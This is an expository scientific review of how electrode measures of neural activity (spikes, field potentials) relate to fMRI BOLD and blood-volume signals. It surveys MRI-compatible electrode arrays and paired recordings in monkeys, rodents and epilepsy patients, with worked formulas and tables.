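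Several newer designs have not reached that stage. Greenhorn and colleagues' array detected spikes of 100 to 400 microvolts in rats, but outside the scanner. *Conducting Polymer Microelectrode Arrays for Simultaneous Electrophysiology and Advanced Brain Imaging* (Middya, Carnicer-Lombarte and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings of single neurons from the surface of rodent cortex with PEDOT:PSS arrays, and found the arrays compatible with magnetic fields up to 9.4 T. In its fMRI demonstration, however, the array stimulated the brain rather than recording from it. Li and colleagues also paired fMRI with stimulation, and say they have not yet combined it with electrical recording.

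An exception to the usual division of labour is WISDEM, a wireless detector that sends both signals through one circuit. Qian, Chen and Yu, in *Wireless Integrated Sensing Detector for simultaneous EEG and MRI (WISDEM)*, use a small oscillator that produces a steady radio wave. (EEG, or electroencephalography, usually means recording the brain's slow voltages from the scalp.) MSUToday (2026) compares the device to an FM broadcaster. Its frequency shifts slightly with the voltage V from the brain:

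f(t) = f₀ + kV(t)

where f₀ is the frequency without any input and k is the circuit's sensitivity. A brain rhythm of 10 hertz adds weak components to the wave, called sidebands, 10 hertz above and below f₀. The circuit also picks up the MRI signal and places it in sidebands further from f₀. The scanner's coil receives the whole wave, and filters separate the two signals.

According to AACOM's *A multi-modal wireless oscillator array for high-resolution mapping of neurovascular coupling* (2026), a summary from the American association of osteopathic medical colleges, the array runs on a few milliwatts of wireless power. It needs no high-power preamplifier or synchronisation hardware, and it keeps recording while the scanner's gradients switch. In rats with light-sensitive neurons, flashes of light produced field potentials and fMRI responses that were positively correlated. Kosten and colleagues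 warn that light can also heat tissue and create a false BOLD response, so such tests need a control for heating. Because one radio wave carries both the electrical and fMRI signals, researchers also have to rule out leakage between them. The published demonstrations cover field potentials, not single neurons.

| Design | Field | What it did during MRI | Single neurons during fMRI |
|---|---|---|---|
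| Polyimide array (Katz and colleagues) | 9.4 T | Recorded spikes and field potentials with BOLD in rats | Yes |
| Microwire bundles (Zaldivar and colleagues) | 4.7 T | Recorded spikes and field potentials with blood-volume fMRI in monkeys | Yes |
| Thin gold array (Greenhorn and colleagues) | 4.7 T | Detected test pulses in gel | No |
| PEDOT:PSS surface array (Middya and colleagues) | Up to 9.4 T | Stimulated rodent cortex during BOLD fMRI | No |
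| PEDOT:PSS fibre (Li and colleagues) | 11.7 T | Stimulated rat cortex during BOLD fMRI | No |
| Graphene transistors (Kumar and colleagues) | About 7 T | Simulation only | No |
| Wireless oscillator (Qian and colleagues) | — | Recorded field potentials with BOLD in rats | No |

### How few of a voxel's neurons an array records

Even a successful array isolates very few of the neurons in a voxel. If a typical human voxel of 27 cubic millimetres holds 500,000 to a million neurons, each cubic millimetre holds about 18,500 to 37,000. Zaldivar and colleagues' voxels were 1.5 millimetres on each side, or about 3.4 cubic millimetres. At the same density, each would hold 62,500 to 125,000 neurons.

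The team isolated between 13 and 44 neurons in each monkey, often combining sessions from different days. That share ranges from about one neuron in 1,400 (44 out of 62,500) down to about one in 9,600 (13 out of 125,000). Monkey cortex is probably more densely packed with neurons than human cortex, which would make the true share even smaller.

The wires' short reach only partly explains why the bundle isolated so few neurons. A sphere with a radius of 0.14 millimetres, the range of a single tip, has a volume of 0.0115 cubic millimetres and would contain some 200 to 400 neurons, more than the whole bundle isolated. Many of them probably fire too seldom, or produce spikes too small or too similar, for software to separate. The tips also sit close together. Zaldivar, Ives and colleagues (2026) report in *Resting fMRI functional connectivity reflects fluctuations in inhibitory interneuron activity*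 that the tips lie within a volume of about one cubic millimetre, less than a third of the voxel's volume.

A small sample can still follow the voxel's average activity if its neurons tend to rise and fall together. Suppose the array picks n neurons at random, all equally variable, and any two neurons in the voxel have a correlation of ρ. The correlation between the sample's average and the voxel's average is then approximately

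r = √( nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

With 44 neurons and a ρ of 0.1, r is 0.91, so the sample would be a good guide. If ρ is only 0.01, r falls to 0.55. Katz and colleagues' recordings averaged fewer than two neurons each, and even two neurons with a ρ of 0.1 would give an r of 0.43.

Real samples are less favourable because electrodes over-sample large cells, and because neighbouring neurons in Zaldivar and colleagues' monkeys often fluctuated in opposite directions. The sample's average then depends heavily on how many neurons of each kind the electrodes happen to record.

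## What paired recordings show about spikes, field potentials and BOLD

The first recordings to combine fMRI with an electrode inside the cortex used one electrode at a time, so they sampled even less of the tissue than the arrays do. In *Neurophysiological investigation of the basis of the fMRI signal*, Logothetis, Pauls and colleagues (2001) placed the electrode in the primary visual cortex (V1), where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. They studied 10 anaesthetised monkeys in 29 sessions and averaged the neural responses over 619 experiments. They asked whether the BOLD signal follows local firing, measured as multi-unit activity (MUA), or the local field potential (LFP), which mostly reflects synaptic input.

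### The 2001 experiment

The monkeys saw a rotating chequerboard for between 4 and 24 seconds. It reversed direction every second to minimise neural adaptation. The scanner imaged a single slice every quarter of a second, and the team averaged the BOLD signal over a region of about 7 by 2 millimetres around the electrode tip. They measured the LFP between 40 and 130 hertz and MUA between 300 and 1,500 hertz. This LFP band mainly covers the fast rhythms known as gamma and leaves out the slower part of the field potential.

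Both signals rose when the chequerboard appeared, but the LFP rose further above its background noise. The largest increase was at about 73 hertz.

The team then estimated the impulse response, which is the curve h from the earlier equations. They couldn't simply correlate BOLD with neural activity at each delay, because neural activity at one moment resembles the activity just before and after it. If BOLD responded only to activity five seconds earlier, it would still correlate with activity four and six seconds earlier. In a linear system,

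C(τ) = Σ h(k) A(τ − k)

where C(τ) is the covariance between neural activity and the BOLD signal τ seconds later, A is the covariance of the neural activity with itself at different delays, and the sum runs over all delays k. The team filtered the neural signal to make its successive values as unrelated as possible, a step called pre-whitening, and applied the same filter to the BOLD signal. A is then close to zero except at zero delay, where it equals the signal's variance σ², and the sum reduces to

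C(τ) = σ² h(τ)

The covariance at each delay therefore traces out the response curve.

To test the curve, the team convolved it with the neural activity and compared the result with the measured BOLD signal. In two sessions, they estimated the curve while the screen was blank and used it to predict the response to a chequerboard. The LFP accounted for 90.5 per cent of the variance in one session and 76.9 per cent in the other, compared with 72.5 and 62.5 per cent for MUA. Over 460 runs, the mean r² was 0.521 for the LFP and 0.445 for MUA. The fit worsened as the stimulus lasted longer, so the linear model is only an approximation.

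The difference between the two averages is statistically significant, but small enough that a difference in measurement noise could explain it. The expected r² falls in proportion to the reliability of the measurement. If BOLD followed both signals equally closely and MUA were 85 per cent as reliable as the LFP, the expected r² for MUA would be 0.521 × 0.85 ≈ 0.44, almost exactly the observed figure. The LFP did have a higher signal-to-noise ratio than MUA in these recordings. The averages alone therefore don't show that BOLD reflects synaptic input more than firing.

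### The sites where firing faded

Stronger evidence came from about a quarter of the multi-unit responses. At these sites, firing rose when the chequerboard appeared but returned to baseline within two to four seconds, while the chequerboard was still turning. The LFP and BOLD both stayed high for as long as the stimulus lasted.

Elsewhere, firing and the LFP mostly rose and fell together, so either could have produced the BOLD response. The two imaginary populations A and B posed the same problem, because their firing always kept the same ratio during calibration. The two explanations make different predictions where firing faded. If BOLD follows firing, it should peak within about eight seconds after a 2.5-second burst and then decline, even if the stimulus continues for 24 seconds. If BOLD follows the LFP, it should stay high until the stimulus ends, as it did. Logothetis and colleagues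 never found the reverse, a site where MUA followed BOLD and the LFP did not.

They concluded that BOLD reflects the input to an area and the processing within it more than the spikes it sends out. They considered their results incompatible with models in which BOLD is proportional to firing rate. They also cited research suggesting that synaptic activity accounts for much of the brain's demand for glucose. If so, an area could show up on an fMRI map because it receives signals that adjust its activity, even if electrodes there detect no change in firing.

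One objection is that the electrode sampled too little tissue. It picks up the LFP from further away than spikes, so neurons too distant for their spikes to be detected might have kept firing. To check this, the team repeated the experiment outside the scanner with a grid of 16 electrodes and added up the multi-unit signals, giving less weight to more distant ones. They estimated that matching the area covered by the LFP would take about 100 signals, and reached that number by using several recordings from each electrode. The initial burst became slightly stronger, but no sustained response appeared. This only partly answers the objection, because the grid was less than a millimetre across, much smaller than the region over which the team had averaged BOLD, and repeated recordings from one place can't replace recordings from other places.

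The reason firing faded at these sites is uncertain. The team suggests that the neurons may not have distinguished between directions of rotation, in which case reversing the chequerboard's rotation would not have prevented them from adapting. This explanation would not weaken the argument, because BOLD stayed high after the recorded firing had stopped.

### A different response curve at each site

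The impulse response differed between monkeys and between recording sites in the same monkey, which limits how far researchers can reuse a calibration. If the curve at site B is half as tall as the curve at site A, the same neural activity will produce half the BOLD signal at B. A researcher who applies A's curve to both sites will then infer half the actual activity at B. If B's curve is also slower, the researcher will place that activity too late.

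Comparisons within one site are safer because the same curve applies to both conditions. In five sessions, the team showed chequerboards at four contrasts, from 12.5 to 100 per cent, and found that BOLD rose roughly in proportion to neural activity. A voxel that responds twice as strongly to one picture as to another may therefore contain about twice as much activity. Differences in blood vessels could produce the same ratio between two voxels in different parts of the brain. Even so, many human fMRI studies apply one standard curve to the whole brain.

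### When the BOLD signal falls

BOLD can also fall below its baseline, and researchers long disagreed about the reason. The neurons might be less active, or active tissue nearby might divert the blood, an effect known as vascular steal. Shmuel, Augath and colleagues (2006), in *Negative functional MRI response correlates with decreases in neuronal activity*, tested these explanations with simultaneous recordings from V1 in seven anaesthetised monkeys (15 data sets). They showed the monkeys rings of rotating chequers for 20 seconds at a time. One ring covered the part of the visual field that neurons near the electrode responded to, and the other fell outside it.

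The ring that missed the recorded neurons' receptive fields lowered BOLD around the electrode by an average of 0.33 per cent. Spiking fell by 11.6 per cent, the LFP by 5.8 per cent and MUA by 4.9 per cent. Neural activity fell immediately and BOLD followed, so a shortage of blood could not have caused the drop in neural activity.

In the five data sets with the largest neural decreases, trials with a larger drop in neural activity also tended to have a larger drop in BOLD, with an average correlation of 0.485. The correlation fell to about zero when the team compared each trial's neural activity with the BOLD response from a later trial, which suggests that the two decreases were not just unrelated effects of the same stimulus. Local neural activity accounted for 62 per cent of the variance in the time course of the negative response. An inverted copy of the positive response in neighbouring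 tissue, which stood in for vascular steal, accounted for 38 per cent.

Blood vessels may still contribute to the negative BOLD response. In two experiments, a small negative response accompanied a small increase in neural activity. BOLD also fell 1.63 times as far for a given decrease in activity as it rose for an equal increase. If equal changes in activity should produce equal changes in BOLD, the neural decrease explains about 61 per cent (1/1.63) of the negative response. Shmuel and colleagues consider this a conservative estimate, because BOLD levels off when blood flow is high, which makes positive responses look too small. Some of the asymmetry may also begin in the neurons. *Nonlinear Asymmetric Blood Oxygenation Level Dependent Responses in Somatosensory Cortex* also reports uneven positive and negative responses in the cortex that responds to touch, and links them to multi-unit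 firing.

The same five data sets allowed a second comparison of firing with the LFP. For each trial, the team predicted the BOLD time course from each neural signal and correlated the prediction with the measurement:

| Neural signal | Correlation when BOLD rose | Correlation when BOLD fell |
|---|---|---|
| LFP | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| MUA | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Isolated spikes | 0.57 | 0.40 |

The LFP was clearly the best predictor of BOLD increases, as in 2001, but it had no significant advantage for decreases. The negative responses were smaller and noisier, so the recordings could have missed a slight difference. Even so, the LFP's advantage seems to depend on what the tissue is doing.

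### Activity at rest

Correlations recorded without a stimulus can't be explained by a chequerboard driving both signals. In 2008, researchers recorded spontaneous activity in V1 simultaneously with BOLD and found that their slow fluctuations correlated. The correlation peaked when BOLD lagged by about six seconds, a delay similar to that of an ordinary haemodynamic response. It appeared for the spikes of a small group of neurons, multi-unit power and the LFP, and was particularly reliable for LFP power in the gamma range.

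Activity at that one site also correlated with BOLD across much of the visual cortex in both hemispheres. This supports using resting fMRI to study connections between regions, but it makes recordings from a single electrode harder to interpret. A correlation between a neuron's activity and a voxel's BOLD signal doesn't show that the neuron caused the blood response there, because both may follow a fluctuation that extends far beyond them.

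Zaldivar and colleagues used that wider pattern to study individual neurons. They recorded 157 neurons in two face patches, areas of monkey cortex that respond more to faces than to other things. The five monkeys were awake or lightly asleep in a dark scanner, without a task. For each neuron, the team convolved the spike counts with a standard blood response and correlated the result with the signal from every voxel in the brain. They recorded spikes and fMRI simultaneously, but because of the contrast agent the scans measured blood volume, not BOLD.

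The resulting maps had much in common. A single pattern accounted for 41 per cent of the variation between maps in one patch and 38 per cent in the other. It included other face patches and some visual and premotor areas. The strongest correlations were usually far from the electrode. About a third of the neurons had the same map with the signs reversed, because their firing fell when their neighbours' firing rose. If all the neurons fluctuated at the same time and by the same amount, with two thirds rising as one third fell, their average would fluctuate only a third as much as each neuron.

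The team also made maps from the fMRI signal at the electrode and from the LFP. Most neurons' firing had correlations of opposite sign with the face patches and with the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eyes and the cortex. The map from the local fMRI signal contained only positive correlations, and no LFP band fully reproduced the neurons' pattern, although the highest-frequency band came closest. The experiment shows that a neuron's spikes, the LFP and the fMRI signal from the same small area can correlate with different parts of the brain, but it didn't directly test how neural activity drives local blood flow.

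### One response curve for several mice

Nunez-Elizalde and colleagues avoided two limits of the 2001 experiment, anaesthesia and the small number of neurons near a single electrode tip. They recorded from five awake mice with Neuropixels, silicon probes with hundreds of recording sites, while imaging the brain with ultrasound. Like the scans with contrast agent, ultrasound measures blood volume rather than BOLD. The team added up the spikes from all the sites within the imaged slice, which sampled local firing more broadly than one electrode could.

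In the visual cortex at rest, the median correlation between firing rate and the ultrasound signal 2.1 seconds later was 0.34. Smoothing the firing rate with the best-fitting response curve raised the correlation to 0.49 on held-out data. During flashing chequerboards it was 0.55. Firing thus predicted about 24 per cent of the variance (r²) at rest and 30 per cent with stimulation. These figures are for moment-to-moment changes, without averaging over trials. The link held only for slow changes. It was strongest between 0.01 and 0.1 hertz, or cycles of 10 to 100 seconds, and fell to chance at about 0.3 hertz.

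The response curve generalised across recordings much better than in the 2001 experiment. One average curve predicted the ultrasound signal about as well as separate curves for each recording. This held at rest and during stimulation, in both the visual cortex and the hippocampus. The difference between the experiments could come from the species, the anaesthetic or the type of blood signal. Nunez-Elizalde and colleagues tested only two regions and warn that the curve might differ in others, so their result doesn't justify using one curve for the whole human brain.

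In three of the mice, the team placed a second probe in the opposite hemisphere. Smoothed firing in the left and right visual cortex had a correlation of 0.87, about as high as the correlation between the two sides' ultrasound signals. After the team subtracted the part of each ultrasound signal predictable from local firing, the two sides shared much less variation. The widespread correlations in blood volume therefore came largely from widespread firing, not just from heartbeat, breathing or movement.

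### Evidence from people

Ojemann, Ramsey and Ojemann (2013) point out in their review, *Relation between functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and single neuron*, that human recordings from inside the brain come almost entirely from patients with severe epilepsy. Doctors choose the electrode locations for medical reasons. Few patients have electrodes that can isolate single neurons, and fewer still have them in a region that researchers want to compare with fMRI.

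Laurent, Jacques and colleagues (2025), in *A tight relationship between BOLD fMRI activation/deactivation and increase/decrease*, studied two such patients. Both had fine wires in the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain important for recognising faces. The first patient's wires lay in the outer part, where BOLD is higher for faces than for objects, and the second patient's lay in the inner part, where it is lower. During the electrode recordings, the patients watched six images a second, and every fifth image was a face. They had their fMRI scans a few months later, with a slower version of the same task.

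The neurons' responses nearly always went in the same direction as BOLD. In the first patient, 40 of 45 face-selective neurons fired more for faces than for objects. In the second, 95 of 99 fired less for faces. Of those 95, 34 showed no significant response to images in general, so faces seem to have pushed their firing below its resting level. The other 61 might have fired less for faces only because objects excited them more.

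These proportions come from only one site in each of two people. The neurons in each patient are not independent tests of the link with BOLD, and the team may have counted some of them more than once, because the wires stayed in place for days. The two sites were also in opposite hemispheres, though Laurent and colleagues reply that earlier fMRI studies found the same contrast between the inner and outer parts on both sides of the brain. The separate sessions also rule out a trial-by-trial comparison.

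Simultaneous recordings in people have so far mainly measured field potentials. In *Measurement of the Mapping between Intracranial EEG and fMRI Recordings*, Carmichael, Vulliemoz and colleagues (2024) scanned three patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain. While the patients tapped their fingers against their thumbs, BOLD in the hand area rose with high-gamma power, most strongly at 69 hertz in two patients and 91 hertz in the third. BOLD fell as beta power, between 15 and 29 hertz, increased. At rest, the correlations were weaker and varied more between patients.

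High gamma was the best single predictor during the movement. Across both conditions, however, the best model used a statistical summary of the whole frequency spectrum, and it did much better than a model that used the average power in the usual bands. Some LFP frequencies rise with BOLD while others fall, so the LFP is not a single predictor.

Rashnavadi, Sabaroedin and colleagues (2026), in *Static and Dynamic Resting‐State fMRI Connectivity Show Frequency‐Resolved Associations With Intracranial EEG*, simultaneously recorded electrical activity and BOLD in a much larger group, 48 adults at rest with electrodes deep in the brain. For each pair of sites, they measured how closely the electrical power at one followed the power at the other, and did the same for BOLD, rather than comparing the size of the two signals at each site. Pairs with a stronger electrical correlation also had a stronger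 BOLD correlation, in all six frequency bands. The link disappeared when the team matched the electrical data from one pair of sites with the BOLD data from another, so it depended on where the electrodes were.

The results for changes over time were weaker. The team divided the recordings into overlapping two-minute windows and found that BOLD correlations between a pair of sites were higher when the pair's electrical correlations were higher than usual. This held in the alpha, beta and low-gamma bands. The result was no longer statistically significant when the team increased or decreased the smoothing of the images, or used windows that did not overlap, although the estimates stayed positive. The experiment is good evidence that fMRI can show which sites tend to be active together, but much weaker evidence that it can follow minute-to-minute changes in that pattern. The recordings did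 not include spikes, so they can't show whether firing would have predicted BOLD better.

### The case for spikes

In the awake mice, firing rate predicted the blood signal as well as the gamma and high-gamma LFP did, and better than slower field potentials. The probe in these mice pooled spikes from many more sites than a single electrode does. Together with the small gap between the 2001 averages, this result suggests that spikes may have seemed a worse predictor than the LFP partly because a single electrode measured them badly.

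A further argument for spikes is that the LFP depends on how closely neurons are synchronised, as well as on how active they are. Suppose n neurons each contribute a fluctuating voltage with variance s², and any two of these voltages have a correlation of ρ. The power of their sum is

P = ns²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 10,000 neurons and a ρ of 0.01, the bracket is about 101. If ρ doubles to 0.02, the bracket is about 201, so the power almost doubles although no neuron has become more active. If blood flow depends on the total activity of the individual cells, blood flow need not change. Hermes, Nguyen and Winawer (2017), in *Neuronal synchrony and the relation between the blood-oxygen-level dependent response*, therefore modelled BOLD and the field potential as two separate measurements of the same population of neurons, rather than trying to convert one directly into the other. Firing rate has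 the advantage that it doesn't rise merely because neurons fire in step.

Spikes and synaptic input are also hard to separate in ordinary conditions. Nearby cortical neurons excite and inhibit one another, so their firing produces much of the synaptic activity around them. Logothetis and colleagues expected an area's output to correlate with its synaptic currents most of the time. A researcher who sees BOLD rise in response to a picture can therefore reasonably infer that local firing rose too, even if the blood vessels respond mainly to synaptic activity.

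This weakens the 2001 reading as a general rule for interpreting fMRI, but it doesn't explain the sites where firing faded and BOLD stayed high. The mouse experiment couldn't test that case properly because each chequerboard lasted only about two seconds, so firing that faded after two to four seconds would hardly have had time to separate from the LFP. Shmuel and colleagues also describe how both sets of results could be true. If firing follows the LFP when input is weak but levels off when it is strong, firing and the LFP will predict small BOLD changes equally well and the LFP will predict large ones better, even if BOLD depends only on the LFP.

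The best predictor also need not control the blood vessels. In the mice, the correlation with blood volume was 0.63 for probable inhibitory neurons and 0.45 for probable excitatory ones. Most of the inhibitory neurons are likely of a type whose activation reduces blood flow. Nunez-Elizalde and colleagues suggest that these neurons predict blood volume well because each one receives input from many excitatory neurons, so its firing reflects the activity of the whole neighbourhood.

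The choice of neurons also affects the comparison with BOLD. In *Simultaneous single-cell calcium imaging of neuronal population activity and brain-wide BOLD fMRI*, Ubaghs, Boehringer and colleagues (2026) filmed 236 neurons in five awake mice during fMRI while puffs of air moved the animals' whiskers. They used calcium signals as a substitute for spikes. Together, the neurons predicted local BOLD better than shuffled data did. But neurons close to a blood vessel often had a negative relationship with BOLD, while the relationship for those further away varied more and was often positive. An electrode beside a vessel could therefore make firing look like a poor predictor of BOLD, or reverse the sign of the relationship. A fairer test of the 2001 interpretation would use awake animals, many electrode sites across the imaged tissue, and stimuli long enough for firing to fade.

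## Where electrodes and BOLD disagree

In most paired recordings, BOLD rises and falls with some measure of nearby neural activity, though researchers dispute which measure predicts it best. In others, the link has weakened, disappeared or changed direction. The disagreement can also come from the electrode, which can miss activity that the blood vessels respond to.

### Single sites and larger patches of cortex

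*Spatial relationship between neuronal activity and BOLD functional MRI* (2004) compared BOLD with single-unit and multi-unit activity across a large part of area 18, a visual area of cat cortex. BOLD rose in proportion to firing at the scale of several millimetres, but the correlation varied substantially at individual electrode sites. The researchers concluded that a BOLD increase reliably predicts neural activity only at scales above a millimetre.

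Some of this difference would appear even if BOLD followed the tissue's average activity perfectly, because a smaller sample of sites follows that average less closely. If the readings at any two sites correlated at 0.3, the earlier formula for small samples would give a correlation with BOLD of 0.55 for one site and 0.90 for the average of ten.

The blood signal also spreads into tissue around the active neurons. In recordings that combined ultrasound with Neuropixels probes in three regions of the visual pathway of awake mice, this spread was about 300 micrometres relative to local firing. BOLD may spread further than the blood volume measured by ultrasound, because deoxygenated blood drains into veins that carry it away from the active tissue. A voxel three millimetres wide contains most of a 300-micrometre spread, but much of the signal in a half-millimetre voxel could come from activity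 in neighbouring tissue. Reducing voxel size therefore doesn't make the location of neural activity proportionally more precise.

### A second grating that raised firing and lowered BOLD

Spikes and field potentials usually rise together, but in a 2011 experiment, researchers separated them by showing awake monkeys either a grating (parallel stripes) or a plaid (two gratings overlaid at different angles). Each V1 neuron responds most strongly to stripes at a particular angle. Adding a second grating excites neurons tuned to its angle, but it can also inhibit neurons that respond to the first, which is called cross-orientation inhibition.

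The single grating produced strong gamma rhythms in the LFP and a clear multi-unit response. The plaid reduced gamma power and increased multi-unit activity. BOLD followed gamma, so it was lower for the plaid, even though the neurons fired more.

Here BOLD gives the wrong direction for the change in firing, which is worse than getting its size wrong. Suppose a researcher had shown gratings at several contrasts, found that BOLD rose with firing, and used that relationship to interpret the plaid. Even if that calibration had been accurate for every grating, the researcher would have concluded that the second grating made the neurons less active, when it made them more active.

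Average firing went up for the plaid while BOLD went down. Poor sampling can weaken a correlation, but it doesn't easily explain these opposite changes, so the result also counts against the view that firing predicts BOLD less well than the LFP only because electrodes measure firing badly. Treating gamma as a measure only of how closely neurons are synchronised doesn't explain the result either. If BOLD followed the total activity of the cells, it should still have risen.

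Gamma rhythms don't necessarily control the blood vessels. When researchers raised or lowered the activity of pyramidal neurons alone in mice, the LFP changed markedly, but the arteries' diameter hardly did. Gamma power in the monkeys may have tracked some other process that the plaid also reduced, such as the activity of particular inhibitory cells.

Different kinds of input may also affect the vessels differently. *Modality-specific neurovascular coupling via layer-segregated arteriole networks* compared gentle touch in mice with the activation of nociceptors, the nerve cells that detect harmful stimuli. The two produced markedly different blood-flow responses across the depth of the cortex. The paper's hypothesis was that blood flow depends on the type of input and which layers are active, as well as on the amount of activity. If so, two stimuli could produce the same total firing but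 different BOLD signals.

### Blood that arrives before the trial

Sirotin and Das (2009) found a blood signal that didn't depend on a picture. They trained two monkeys to fix their gaze at regular intervals and recorded from V1 with electrodes while imaging the surface of the cortex. They used optical imaging rather than fMRI, which let them measure blood volume and blood oxygenation separately from the light the cortex reflected at two wavelengths.

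When the monkeys saw a stimulus, spikes and local field potentials predicted the blood response well. But blood volume also rose and fell in time with the trials when the room was dark. It began to increase before each expected trial, and the effect was almost as large as the response to a visual stimulus. Neither local spiking nor local field potentials predicted this change in blood volume. Arteries in V1 seemed to widen in preparation for the task.

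In 2012, the same laboratory reported that the two responses add:

B(t) = S(t) + T(t)

The measured blood signal (B) was the sum of a part evoked by the stimulus (S) and a part that followed the timing of the task (T). This held across the full range of stimulus intensities, down to total darkness, where only T remained. Once the researchers had separated out T, S was proportional to local spiking.

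The 2012 result reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Two pictures shown within the same task share the same T, so subtracting one response from the other leaves only the difference in S. Comparing a task with rest leaves T in the result. T also distorts ratios. If one picture adds 1.0 to the signal, another adds 0.5 and T adds 0.8, the measured responses are 1.8 and 1.3. The weaker response then seems to be 72 per cent of the stronger one, when the true ratio of the neural responses is 50 per cent.

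Mice show a similar division. Pisauro, Benucci and Carandini (2016), in *Local and global contributions to hemodynamic activity in mouse cortex*, imaged the visual cortex of awake animals and described the blood signal as the sum of a local and a global part. The local part appeared where the cortex should respond to the stimulus. The global part extended beyond the visual cortex, varied from trial to trial, and correlated with pupil diameter, which suggests that it reflects arousal. Pisauro and colleagues inferred the neural signal from the stimulus in this analysis, so the experiment doesn't show what an electrode would have detected during the global fluctuations.

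Arousal could also explain the monkeys' blood signal. An animal that expects a trial becomes more alert, and alertness involves cells deep in the brain whose long fibres release noradrenaline and other chemicals across the cortex. Some of these act directly on blood vessels. In that case, neural activity far from the electrode would cause the signal.

### Matching maps and mismatched time courses in resting rats

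Resting-state recordings have no trial or stimulus to subtract. In a 2024 study, researchers recorded fMRI and LFPs simultaneously in eight rats. Six had electrodes in both the primary motor cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in combining information, and the other two had an electrode only in the anterior cingulate. Each scan lasted 20 minutes, with one image a second.

For each electrode, the team made two maps of the brain. One showed how strongly each voxel's BOLD signal correlated with BOLD around the electrode, and the other showed how strongly it correlated with gamma power at the electrode, convolved with a standard response curve for rodents. Under light sedation, the correlation between the two maps was 0.95 for the motor cortex and 0.85 for the anterior cingulate.

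The time courses matched much less well. The correlation between gamma power and BOLD at the same site was 0.37 in the motor cortex and 0.18 in the anterior cingulate. After correcting for noise, the team estimated that gamma power could account for at most 35 per cent of the variation over time in the motor cortex's BOLD signal.

They proposed that much of the remainder comes from activity that electrodes can't detect. Some rare inhibitory neurons release nitric oxide, which widens blood vessels, but these neurons are too few to affect the LFP noticeably. Astrocytes also act on vessels, as do the chemicals that distant cells release during arousal. If this undetected activity travels along the same anatomical connections as the activity electrodes detect, the two could produce similar maps while rising and falling at different times.

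Measurement noise alone would produce the same pattern. If the noise in the electrode's reading is uncorrelated with every voxel's signal, it shrinks every value on the gamma map by the same factor, the square root of the electrode's reliability. Uniform scaling doesn't change the correlation between two maps, so the maps can agree almost perfectly while the time courses agree poorly.

The team's correction was meant to account for this. The correlation between maps was 0.58 for single scans and 0.95 for maps averaged over all 159 motor-cortex scans. The researchers calculated how much noise would cause that drop and assumed the time courses were equally noisy. A simplified version of their calculation gives nearly the same answer. Noise multiplied the correlation between maps by 0.58/0.95 ≈ 0.61, so the true correlation between the time courses would be 0.37/0.61 ≈ 0.61, and r² about 37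 per cent.

The assumption is doubtful because each value on a single-scan map is itself a correlation over 1,200 images, which averages out much of the moment-to-moment noise. A time course has no such averaging and could easily be noisier. If noise reduced the time course's correlation with gamma power to 0.4 times its true value, the true correlation would be 0.37/0.4 ≈ 0.93, and gamma power would account for 86 per cent of the BOLD signal. The 35 per cent is therefore not a firm upper limit.

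A second test has the same weakness. The researchers subtracted the part of every voxel's signal that gamma power could predict, and the BOLD maps hardly changed. But a predictor with a correlation of 0.37 removes only 14 per cent of the variance (0.37²) at the electrode site. If the low correlation came from electrode noise, most of the true neural signal would remain after the subtraction, so the maps would survive in that case too.

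When the rats were awake, the correlation over time fell to 0.04 in the motor cortex and 0.10 in the anterior cingulate. The researchers attribute at least some of the drop to movement and other bodily fluctuations. If that is right, noise in this setup can hide nearly all of a real link. Researchers could measure that noise by placing two electrodes in the same region and checking how well their gamma power agrees over time.

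Independent experiments show that blood flow can change in response to activity that electrodes barely detect. Stimulating neurons that produce nitric oxide widened arteries in mice without a corresponding change in neural population activity. Stimulating astrocytes with light produced a BOLD response. In awake mice, spontaneous fluctuations in blood volume continued after researchers blocked local spiking, excitatory input from other neurons and noradrenaline receptors.

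An electrode may detect the effect of some of these cells on their neighbours, even if it can't detect the cells themselves. *Type-I nNOS neurons orchestrate cortical neural activity and vasomotion* reports that destroying one type of nitric-oxide neuron on one side of the mouse cortex reduced both the resting fluctuations in blood volume and the LFP's slow delta rhythm.

Some of the resting BOLD signal therefore probably comes from sources that electrodes miss, but the rat recordings don't show how much. The journal's reviewers similarly judged the gap between the spatial and temporal correlations convincing but the evidence for invisible activity incomplete.

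### Two populations with different effects on blood

Researchers can also lose information by adding together the firing of the relevant neurons, even when electrodes detect those neurons. In *Brainwide blood volume reflects opposing neural populations* (2026), Landemard, Krumin and colleagues recorded blood volume with ultrasound and firing with Neuropixels probes in mice. They used whisker movements as a sign of arousal. They called neurons that fired more during these movements Arousal+ neurons, and those that fired less Arousal− neurons.

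The two populations had different haemodynamic response functions. The model that worked therefore gives each its own curve:

B(t) = (h₊ * N₊)(t) + (h₋ * N₋)(t)

where B is blood volume, N₊ and N₋ are the firing of the two populations, and h₊ and h₋ are their response curves. The usual model adds N₊ and N₋ first and applies one curve to the total, which is correct only if the two curves are the same.

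The summed contributions of Arousal+ and Arousal− neurons predicted blood volume better than total firing did. According to The Transmitter's *Arousal neurons’ activity explains brain’s blood flow dynamics in mice*, this was true both when the mice were awake and when they slept. Arousal+ neurons fired more during wakefulness, and Arousal− neurons fired more during sleep. The model's accuracy across brain states matters more than its better fit, which alone would mean little because a model with two curves will always fit the data used to build it at least as well as a model with one.

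Recordings of almost 19,000 neurons showed that both populations exist throughout the brain, but in different proportions. Arousal+ neurons are more common in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and Arousal− neurons are plentiful in the secondary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. These proportions can make one rule look like several. Suppose that arousal makes each Arousal+ neuron fire two more spikes a second and each Arousal− neuron two fewer. Suppose also that a change of one spike a second changes blood volume by 3 units in an Arousal+ neuron and by 1 unit in an Arousal− neuron, in the same direction as the firing. These numbers are invented, and real response curves also differ in their timing. For 100 neurons in each of three regions, the changes would be:

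| Arousal+ neurons | Arousal− neurons | Total firing (spikes per second) | Blood volume (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | +40 | +280 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | +200 |
| 40 | 60 | −40 | +120 |

All three regions follow the same rule, but a researcher who recorded only total firing would conclude that blood volume rises with firing in the top region, changes when firing does not in the middle one, and moves in the opposite direction to firing in the bottom one. Landemard and colleagues report that the mix of populations largely explains the apparent differences between regions in the real data. The mix also explains how an earlier study from their laboratory, by Nunez-Elizalde and colleagues, could have found a single response curve that worked fairly well for pooled firing. That study tested the curve in only two regions, which may have had similar mixes.

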